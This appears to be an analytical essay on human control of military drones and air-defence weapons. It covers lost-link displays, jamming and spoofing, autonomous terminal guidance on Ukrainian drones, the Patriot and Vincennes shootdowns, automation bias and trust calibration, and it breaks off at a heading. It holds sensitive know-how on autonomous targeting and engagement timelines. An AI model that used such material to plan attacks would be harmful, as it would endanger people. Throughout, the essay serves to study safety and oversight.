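When a link fails, a careless display leaves the last position and mode on the screen, where they look just like current data. Suppose a reconnaissance drone flying at 50 metres per second loses its link at 14:02:10, with a four-minute timer. By 14:03:45 it has flown 4.75 km, so a frozen symbol on the map is nearly five kilometres out. A better display would separate what the system knows from what it predicts:

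| | Careless display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Symbol at the last position | "Last report 95 s ago", a predicted position and a growing area of uncertainty |
| Mode | "Waypoint" | "Waypoint at last report" |
| Next action | Nothing | "Turns for home in 2 min 25 s if the plan is working" |
| Link | "Lost" | "Uplink and downlink lost" |
| Reconnection | "Link OK" | "Aircraft climbing at full power. Your throttle is at idle. Match before taking control." |

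Hobbs suggests a similar countdown for air traffic controllers' screens. There is little evidence behind such designs. Hobbs found no published research on how best to keep pilots aware of the state of the link, and some pilots judged the link by how snowy the camera picture looked. The table is therefore a reasoned proposal that would need testing with crews.

The words "if the plan is working" matter because the operator cannot check whether it is. An aircraft that has lost its link may also be unable to carry out its fallback.

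### The Reaper that did not turn back

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over northern Afghanistan. According to its official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, operators lost control of the aircraft during a combat mission, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area. The Reaper hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m., with no reports of civilian injuries.

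In 2010, Chivers, Gall and colleagues added details from leaked military incident reports in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*. The Reaper had lost its satellite link, and its pilot in the United States repeatedly tried to restore it. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter to shoot the drone down before it could reach Tajikistan. The link came back after the fighter's missile destroyed the drone's engine. The controllers could no longer save the aircraft, so they steered it into the mountainside. The Air Force's statement does not mention that the link returned.

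The failure of the fallback was more worrying. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, the aircraft "did not go into failsafe mode" after the Air Force lost control of it. None of these accounts explains why. In *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, an Air Force spokesman told Security Management that the service did not know how or why its operators had lost control.

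The fighter was the real fallback that night, available because the United States controlled the sky and had a jet within reach. Other crews have had no such backup. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* reports that four Predators armed with Hellfire missiles disappeared after their pilots lost the satellite link. Their transponders had also stopped, so nobody could track them. Operators can erase data on Predators and Reapers remotely, but Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) points out that this function might not work once the link is dead.

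### Why interference is not just another fault

The failures described so far can result from bad luck or bad design, but an opponent can also cause them on purpose. *Jamming* drowns out a radio signal with noise. *Spoofing* sends a receiver a false signal that it processes as real, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal that makes it calculate the wrong position. *Deception* is the broader term for misleading a sensor or a person, for example with decoys.

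An opponent can choose when to break a link. At Kanoya, the link returned at almost the worst possible time by chance. In battle, links are likely to fail just as an attack begins, when crews are already talking to other units, identifying contacts and deciding whether to fire. Each lost link adds an alarm, a fallback to check and perhaps a handover to another station. The time allowed for a takeover has to account for this extra work, because a crew that needs 25 seconds on a quiet night may need far longer during a raid.

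Interference can also cut off many vehicles at once. If each of four drones is out of contact 1% of the time and the faults are independent, all four will be out of contact together for about a third of a second a year, or one part in 100 million. But a single jammer that reaches all four can keep them out of contact for as long as it is switched on. A control room that keeps one spare crew for emergencies is prepared for independent faults, but not for losing contact with several drones at once. Civil aviation has a milder version of this problem, and Shively and colleagues ask ICAO's panel to consider what happens when one failed communications facility cuts off several aircraft.

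A third difference is what the operator sees on the screen. Jamming usually leaves gaps in the data that a crew can notice, but spoofing can produce a steady, precise position that is wrong. The operator has no reason to doubt it, and a fallback program that uses the same position to guide the vehicle home has no basis for rejecting it.

The loss of a secret American RQ-170 drone over Iran in 2011 shows how this might look from a control station, whatever the cause. According to Common Dreams' *The Rise of the Killer Drones* (2012), one of the aircraft's three data streams failed and began to send inaccurate information, and then the signal vanished. After a ten-week investigation, US officials still could not say exactly what had happened. If that account is right, the crew received inaccurate data before they lost the signal, and a lost-link warning would have alerted them only to the loss.

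The best defence on the display is probably to compare sources that do not fail together. If satellite navigation and a camera that matches the terrain give positions three kilometres apart, the screen should show both positions and the disagreement, because neither source would support an average of the two. This will produce more warnings in the places where crews already get too many. Crews whose aircraft fly through jamming every day will learn to ignore them, as the crew at Kanoya may have done after daily link trouble.

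Interference also changes how long the timeout should be. If the timeout is short, an opponent can send a drone home by briefly interrupting the link, but a long timeout leaves the drone following an old command over hostile ground. No setting avoids both problems, which is one reason designers have looked for ways to complete the mission without a link.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

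In Ukraine, jamming was stopping so many drones short of their targets that developers shifted control of the final approach to onboard systems. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), which reports the Ukrainian ministry's account, describes onboard computers and optical sensors that replace manual guidance at this stage. Earlier in the flight, the drones can also find their position without satellites by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored images.

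Small first-person-view drones work in a similar way. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio and selects it on the video. The software locks onto the target's image, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the target. The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that a module called TFL-1 guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to the module's developers. At 90 km/h, that is 16 to 20 seconds of flight.

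In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a soldier with the call sign Mex, who had used such a drone against a tank, said that without the guidance, "we simply could not hit it". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of one drone's video, in which the drone locks on and continues after losing the signal. These two accounts establish that the method works, but they don't show how often. Its spread is better evidence that units find it useful. According to Trench Art, it reached small quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

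RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, concludes that guidance of this kind makes a drone immune to jamming because it no longer needs a link. That is true once the drone has locked onto its target, but a pilot who steers by radio still needs the link until then. It is less clear how much more drones do by themselves. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement fits better with other accounts. For instance, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes a human choosing the target before the drone continues autonomously.

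So the operator still decides what to attack, but has to decide earlier. While the link lasts, the operator may be able to break off the attack, which amounts to veto control. The operator loses that veto when the link drops, and may not know exactly when that happened. If the link is down and an ambulance pulls up beside the tank ten seconds after the lock, nobody can call the drone off. The operator should therefore treat the lock as the final decision, even when the link holds.

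The interface should therefore outline the exact object that the software is tracking, so that the pilot can see if it has locked onto the wrong one, such as a shed behind the tank. It should also show whether a command to abort would still get through. The pilot needs to know beforehand what the drone will do if it loses sight of the target, which may vary from one drone to the next. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes guidance software that developers sell separately and fit to many kinds of drone. The drone and its guidance software may then have separate modes, as with the US Navy's drone boats.

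### Limits set before launch

People can decide before launch how long a machine may act, where, and against what, in case nobody can reach it in flight. Boulanin and colleagues recommend such limits for autonomous weapons in general. Matthew Corbett, writing in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), gives a reconnaissance example in which jamming cuts a group of drones off from their operators. Each drone switches to tasks loaded before launch and searches set areas, one after another, for the types of equipment on a target list. When it finds something, it flies back towards the place where it lost the link until it can report the location and receive new orders.

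Limits also help the operator, who still knows them after the link fails. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second for ten minutes without contact could be anywhere within 12 km of its last reported position, an area of about 450 square kilometres. If its commander has confined it to a box of two kilometres by three, the crew have to keep track of friendly troops and civilians in only six square kilometres. They also know when the drone will stop searching.

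Some critics think that preset limits make drones too rigid, since a target may drive out of the permitted area or appear a minute after the time runs out. Corbett partly agrees, because today's autonomous drones follow fixed plans and cannot change their tasks without a person. Corbett would like them to work from a commander's intent instead. CSIS objects to caution more generally, arguing that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But it wants American forces to experiment in training and exercises first, and preset limits don't prevent that.

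The opposite criticism is that the machine cannot reliably keep to its limits. An area limit works only if the drone's position data is correct, and spoofing can falsify it. A target limit depends on recognition software that may misclassify a tractor as a launcher. Corbett concedes that identification is uncertain, especially where civilians live. Even a reconnaissance drone that never fires can send artillery the coordinates of the wrong vehicle.

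This second criticism is stronger, but it does not apply equally to every limit. A time limit needs only an onboard clock and no outside signal, so it is the limit to rely on most when navigation is in doubt. Short time limits also reduce the chance that the scene has changed since a person last saw it. For weapons, it seems right to go further and let a drone that has lost its link attack only a target a person had already chosen. Some targets will escape under that rule, and a commander under attack will be tempted to relax it.

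## Approving or vetoing an engagement in seconds

An air-defence crew can have working links and a person at every console and still have too little time to think. The choice between consent and veto control determines which mistake a slow crew risks. A system that waits for consent may let a missile through, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot at a friendly aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience as an engineering psychologist with the American Patriot, a truck-mounted radar and missile system. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement (consent control). In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it (veto control).

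### From radar contact to launch

An engagement has six steps:

1. Detection: the radar finds an object and starts a *track*, a running record of its position, height and speed.
2. Classification: the software compares the track with stored profiles and labels it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
3. Identification: the battery sends an IFF query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
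4. Recommendation: a symbol on the screen marks the track as a threat to engage.
5. Decision window: the crew approve the launch, or let it go ahead by not vetoing it.
6. Launch and flight: the interceptor flies to the target. An operator can still abort it on the way.

The right-hand column of this table lists gaps that mattered in the Patriot accidents of 2003, or could have:

| Step | What the crew can check | What the screen may leave out |
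|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether other radars have the same track | Whether interference created it |
| Classification | The speed and height behind the symbol | How many harmless objects fit the same profile |
| Identification | Whether a reply came | Whether silence means an enemy or a broken transponder |
| Recommendation | Whether it fits the wider air picture | The evidence against it |
| Decision window | The time left and the current mode | Which routine orders will now cause a launch |
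| Flight | Whether the track changes | What the interceptor's own seeker has found |

Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who spent part of the Iraq war with a Patriot battalion, describes the crew's workplace in *Blue On Blue*. Two soldiers sat side by side in a compartment on a truck, each with a radar screen. They could press a tab called "track amplification data" to see whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The threat symbol appeared automatically, but the soldiers had to take this extra step to see evidence that might contradict it.

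That step uses up part of the decision window. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile will land 90 seconds after the radar detects it. The software needs 15 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must leave 40 seconds before impact to hit the missile high enough. That leaves the crew 35 seconds. If they need 20 seconds to examine the track and another 20 to consult battalion headquarters, they don't have time for both.

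### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory factors. The software's profile for anti-radiation missiles was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because it covered types available all over the world, regardless of which ones Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the crew had no cockpit warning of it. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use them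 only if it knew about the failure.

The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that a crew with that picture would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

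According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

The crew had about one minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the system declared it hostile. The British inquiry believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change, which they might have done with a minute but hardly with ten seconds.

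It is also unclear which mode the battery was using. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent control, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot operations in that war as "largely automatic". If the crew did approve the launch, their approval added little protection, because they had only the same track and missing reply that the software had used.

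### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode, but units put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as one was ready. The engagement killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

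This was a mode error like those in airliners. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" is an ordinary status command, but under the standby arrangement the same command made the system fire if it was in automatic mode with a threat on the screen. The director either did not know the mode or had forgotten it.

Accounts differ on what the radar detected. Hawley writes that there was no missile. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and when the interceptor arrived and switched on its own seeker, it found only the F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official inquiry found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The inquiry's public summary gave no more detail. If Hawley is right, a better profile for telling jets from missiles might not have helped, and an IFF query would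 not have helped because there was no object at the false track to reply.

Riggs's unnamed Army sources say the threat looked convincing because several batteries were tracking it and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. Agreement between several radars normally strengthens the evidence for a threat, but it does so much less if the radars are the same type and interference affects them together.

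About 100 miles further south, according to the same sources, another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 of the pair change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Its officers had an order to launch, but they were further back and had more time than the first battery, so they examined the flight data and held fire. This is the best evidence from that night that checking the data behind a symbol can prevent a mistaken launch, although it comes from anonymous sources and the battalion's data recorders were broken.

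The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White's jet. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. They were apparently right, since the sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. If the missiles had been real, the same distrust would have been disastrous.

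An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

### Trained to trust the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, so its software has far more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after units used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and came home confident in it.

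Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training or tactics. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and they practised drills more than judgement. Over the same years, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. The general in charge of air defence later described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

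There were also warnings in the field. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre before the invasion when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that needed to know.

Hawley's team concluded that the crews had shown *automation bias*, meaning that they accepted the machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley blames designers, testers, trainers and commanders far more than individual soldiers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, supports his view. It compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

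Training improved somewhat afterwards. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of new Patriot software. Crews also kept moving to other jobs before they became expert.

### Fifty alarms, nine missiles

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that the software recognises all nine missiles and misclassifies one friendly sortie in 1,000:

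- True alarms: 9
- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18%

The software is right about 99.9% of friendly flights, yet a crew that sees a missile symbol and knows nothing else should think it more likely to be a friendly aircraft. (By coincidence, 18% is also the share of Patriot's 11 engagements by American units that hit friendly aircraft, which is a different figure.)

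The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Counting six more Iraqi missiles | 15 | 41 | 27% |
| One friendly sortie in 10,000 misclassified | 9 | 4.1 | 69% |
| A separate check removes nine false alarms in ten | 9 | 4.1 | 69% |
| An attack with 900 missiles | 900 | 41 | 96% |

The six extra missiles are real, and Patriot units did not fire at them because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The error rate of one in 1,000 is invented. The example also gives each sortie only one chance to cause an alarm, although about 60 Patriot units were watching and could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It omits false tracks with no aircraft behind them. It also spreads the threats evenly over the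 month, but a crew that has just heard of a launch has good reason to take the next symbol more seriously.

Crews might reasonably fire at every alarm even when only 18% of alarms are real. They would shoot at 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles, which makes sense only if one missile getting through is more than 4.6 times as bad as losing one friendly aircraft. In 2003 the Army feared that chemical warheads would land among thousands of soldiers, so many commanders would have accepted that trade. With a separate check, crews would shoot at far fewer friendly aircraft for each missile stopped, provided that the check fits into the decision window and seldom rejects a real missile.

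IFF is supposed to be that check. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted version had "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already known from exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that described electronic identification as having "low reliability". IFF fails too often to remove nine in ten false alarms.

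The last row of the table shows when automatic mode is justified. In a mass attack, nearly every symbol is a missile, and a crew that stops to examine each one will be overwhelmed. The Board thought such a design would be needed for heavy missile attacks, but called it a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. That difference in traffic could make the design unsuitable for Iraq even if the software were equally accurate in both settings.

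### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain authorised two missiles, which destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

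The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data that the ship's Aegis system had recorded. Most of what the sensors had measured was right, and much of what people told the captain was wrong:

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF reply | Civilian code | Military code linked to F-14s |

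The false IFF report probably came from a misplaced query window. An operator had set the window over the airport and seems to have left it there after the airliner moved on, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to remember each altitude reading from a smaller display and compare it with the next, in a noisy room during a gun battle. The investigators also thought that the crew had expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit.

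The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. The ship was under consent control, and he based his decision on what other people told him. It isn't clear that more human involvement would have helped, but a simple automatic label reading "climbing" might have. Investigators recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude.

Patriot crews in 2003 trusted incorrect output from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes misread output that was largely correct. (In 2024 the crew of the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, had both problems.) Removing automation in response to the Patriot losses could therefore lead to more accidents like that of the Vincennes. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot, although crews of both systems had to judge radar tracks very quickly.

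### The F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. The same day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that suspicion first fell on surface-to-air missiles, which would have added the case to the list that began with the Tornado.

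A day later, people familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the safe ejections suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind.

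Central Command has not publicly confirmed this. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service list the three jets as losses to friendly fire, a category that does not identify who fired. A long wait is not unusual. The inquiry into White's death took more than 20 months to reach the public, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

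If the reports are right, a pilot in a cockpit made the decision, and the losses are not evidence about automatic launches from the ground. They would instead resemble earlier cases of aircraft mistakenly attacking their own side. In 2003 an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed was an enemy missile site. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected over the strait on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command, in a preliminary assessment, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Investigators have not yet explained that case either.

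### What experiments add

Accidents show that people accept bad advice from machines, but not how often. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

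Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to military decision aids in 2004. She argued that people tend to stop looking for evidence against a solution once a computer offers it, and that time pressure makes this worse. Neither consent nor veto control removes the problem. Skitka's students still had to act on the bad recommendation themselves, which is close to consent control.

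Consent may nevertheless work better than veto. In 2002 Heath Ruff and colleagues compared the two with 12 people supervising one, two or four simulated drones. The computer's recommendations were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Participants performed clearly better with consent control than with veto or fully manual control. This evidence is useful but limited, because the study was small and its task allowed more time than a missile engagement does.

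More recent experiments framed the choice as whether to kill. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed 558 people images of targets in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians or allies. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, even though the researchers had told them the robot could be wrong.

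Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, also in 2024, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or a computer. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the computer. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. The pattern would fit the Patriot crews, who knew the system's routines well but had heard little about its errors.

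None of these participants belonged to a trained air-defence crew. Practice might make soldiers better at resisting bad advice, or they might be worse at it because disobeying the system can get their unit killed. An experiment with real crews would also need long quiet periods and very rare errors.

### Is the human role a formality?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reviewed 28 air-defence systems and several accidents in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that armed forces have added automation to these systems step by step over decades, without openly deciding how much of the decision a person should keep. Operators came to supervise more, with less understanding of how the software selects targets, less knowledge of the situation and less time. Because these weapons are old, legal and defensive, states treat this arrangement as normal. Bode and Watts worry that it sets the standard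 for newer autonomous weapons, which states can describe as under human control because somebody is sitting at a console.

Hawley, writing from inside the Army, supports much of this. Patriot has long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

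The counterargument is that people cannot approve or veto engagements fast enough. Hawley agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After the second friendly-fire shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission. No more missiles arrived after that, but Hawley writes that the restriction in effect put Patriot out of action, because permission would often have come too late.

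The reply is convincing for mass missile attacks, but it does not justify leaving a battery in automatic mode for a month in which nearly everything overhead is friendly. The speed of a missile also does not excuse poor crew training or a display that hides contrary evidence. A commander could keep consent control as the normal mode and switch to veto control during a large attack.

The switch cannot depend only on the software's labels. A rule such as "automatic against missiles, consent against aircraft" would have saved neither jet in 2003, because the system had labelled both as missiles. The commander would need evidence from a source that does not fail in the same way as the radar, such as a satellite that detects missile launches. Each switch is also a mode change that every crew must notice, and the F/A-18 was lost because one person misjudged the mode.

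The Army has since moved partly in this direction. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, but without turning "ready" into an order to fire. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley adds that the Army was backing away from fully automatic use, "albeit slowly".

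Explicit consent is useful only if the crew can check the evidence before giving it. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends showing the uncertainty and age of the data, collecting the relevant evidence in one compact place, letting operators open a sensor view with a single action, and measuring how long they take to verify a target. For a Patriot crew, this could mean putting speed, change in height, IFF status and the number of independent sensors next to the threat symbol. In the example with a 35-second window, examining the track might then take five seconds instead of 20, leaving the crew time to call headquarters.

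## Matching trust to what the system can do

In April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly jet. When the system reported 15 missiles soon afterwards, the battery's officers held fire because they no longer trusted what the screen showed, even though the software had not changed since the day before.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of it in 2004. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore it where it would have helped.

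Lee and See also want trust to be specific to the function and the conditions, rather than a single opinion of the whole system. An operator may have good reason to trust a drone's navigation but not its target recognition, or to trust both only by day.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An overloaded operator may leave on an autopilot they distrust because nobody is free to fly manually. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they don't trust. Heavy use of a system is therefore weak evidence that crews trust it, let alone that they should.

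### When relying on the machine pays

An operator should rely on the machine when its errors can be expected to cost less than the operator's own:

**chance of a machine error × its cost < chance of a human error × its cost**

Both chances must apply to the present situation. In an invented example, software on a reconnaissance drone sorts vehicles into missile launchers and lorries. It examines 1,000 pictures, 900 clear and 100 taken through smoke.

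| Who decides | Right in clear pictures | Right in smoke | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software always | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Operator always | 90% | 75% | 88.5% |
| Software in clear pictures, operator in smoke | 98% | 75% | 95.7% |

An operator who knows only the overall figures would always rely on the software, and would get 40 of the smoky pictures wrong instead of 25. To get the best result, the operator has to know to stop relying on it when the pictures are smoky.

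Whether to rely on the software also depends on how much harm each error does. In clear pictures the software errs a fifth as often as the operator, so relying on it is right unless its errors do, on average, more than five times as much harm as the operator's. That could happen if an artillery battery fires at whatever they report, and the software tends to mistake lorries for launchers while the operator tends to miss launchers.

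An opponent can also change the mix of situations. If smoke obscures half the pictures, the software is right only 79% of the time and the operator 82.5%, so an operator who never relies on the software now does better than one who always does. The software is no less accurate on either kind of picture than before, but its overall reliability has fallen because the enemy is using smoke to obscure more of them.

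Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should shift their attention from the model's reliability to how well people and machines fit together under uncertainty. The table partly supports this, because the best team outperforms either member alone. But the operator can't divide the work sensibly without knowing how reliable the software is in smoke, so armed forces need more detailed reliability figures as well as better teams.

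### Measuring an attitude

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask operators how much they trust the system. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm searching for survivors. Participants answered a standard 14-question scale before each session. During the search they reported changes in their trust in steps of 5%, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report. A crew in combat could not tolerate such frequent reporting and interruptions.

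Researchers can instead observe reliance, for example by counting how often people change their answer after receiving advice. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but reliance depends on workload, skill and orders as well as trust.

*Signal detection theory* gives a more exact measure of reliance. Take a soldier whose rifle carries an identification device. Friendly soldiers' equipment answers its query, and if nothing answers, the device shows "unknown". Suppose that without the device the soldier shoots at 80% of enemies and 20% of friends. When it shows "unknown", the soldier shoots at 90% of enemies and 40% of friends. Two numbers describe each pair of rates, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

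- Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(share of enemies shot) − *z*(share of friends shot), measures how well the soldier tells them apart.
- The criterion, *c* = −½ × [*z*(share of enemies shot) + *z*(share of friends shot)], measures readiness to shoot. A lower number means more ready.

Sensitivity hardly changes, from 1.68 to 1.53, but the criterion drops from 0 to −0.51. The drop measures how far the soldier relies on the device. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy were equally bad, the best criterion would be ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*, where *p* is the share of "unknown" contacts that are enemies. For *p* = 67% this gives −0.46, so the soldier relies on the device about the right amount. For *p* = 80% it gives −0.90, so the soldier relies on it too little. But shooting a friend is usually worse, which would raise the best criterion.

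Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands used this method in 2009 with 24 people in a simulated combat task. Half of them knew how reliable the device was, and their criterion followed its reliability more closely than the other half's did. The watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know how reliable their identification system was.

Physiological measures of trust include eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity. Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who reported more trust in an automated car checked on it less often. Kumar Akash and colleagues (2018) trained software to detect trust from brain activity and skin conductance in 45 people. The software was right about 71% of the time. That is better than guessing but far too unreliable for deciding when to take control of a weapon away from its operator.

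The measures can give conflicting results. In the combat task, people's reported trust in the device correlated with their reliance on it, but their belief about its reliability did not. Measures can also be ambiguous, since an operator's heart may race from distrust of the drone or from fear of incoming fire. To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers also need a record of how reliable the machine was at each moment. For example, an operator who checks constantly has too little trust if the machine is working, but the right amount if it is failing.

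### Showing how sure the machine is

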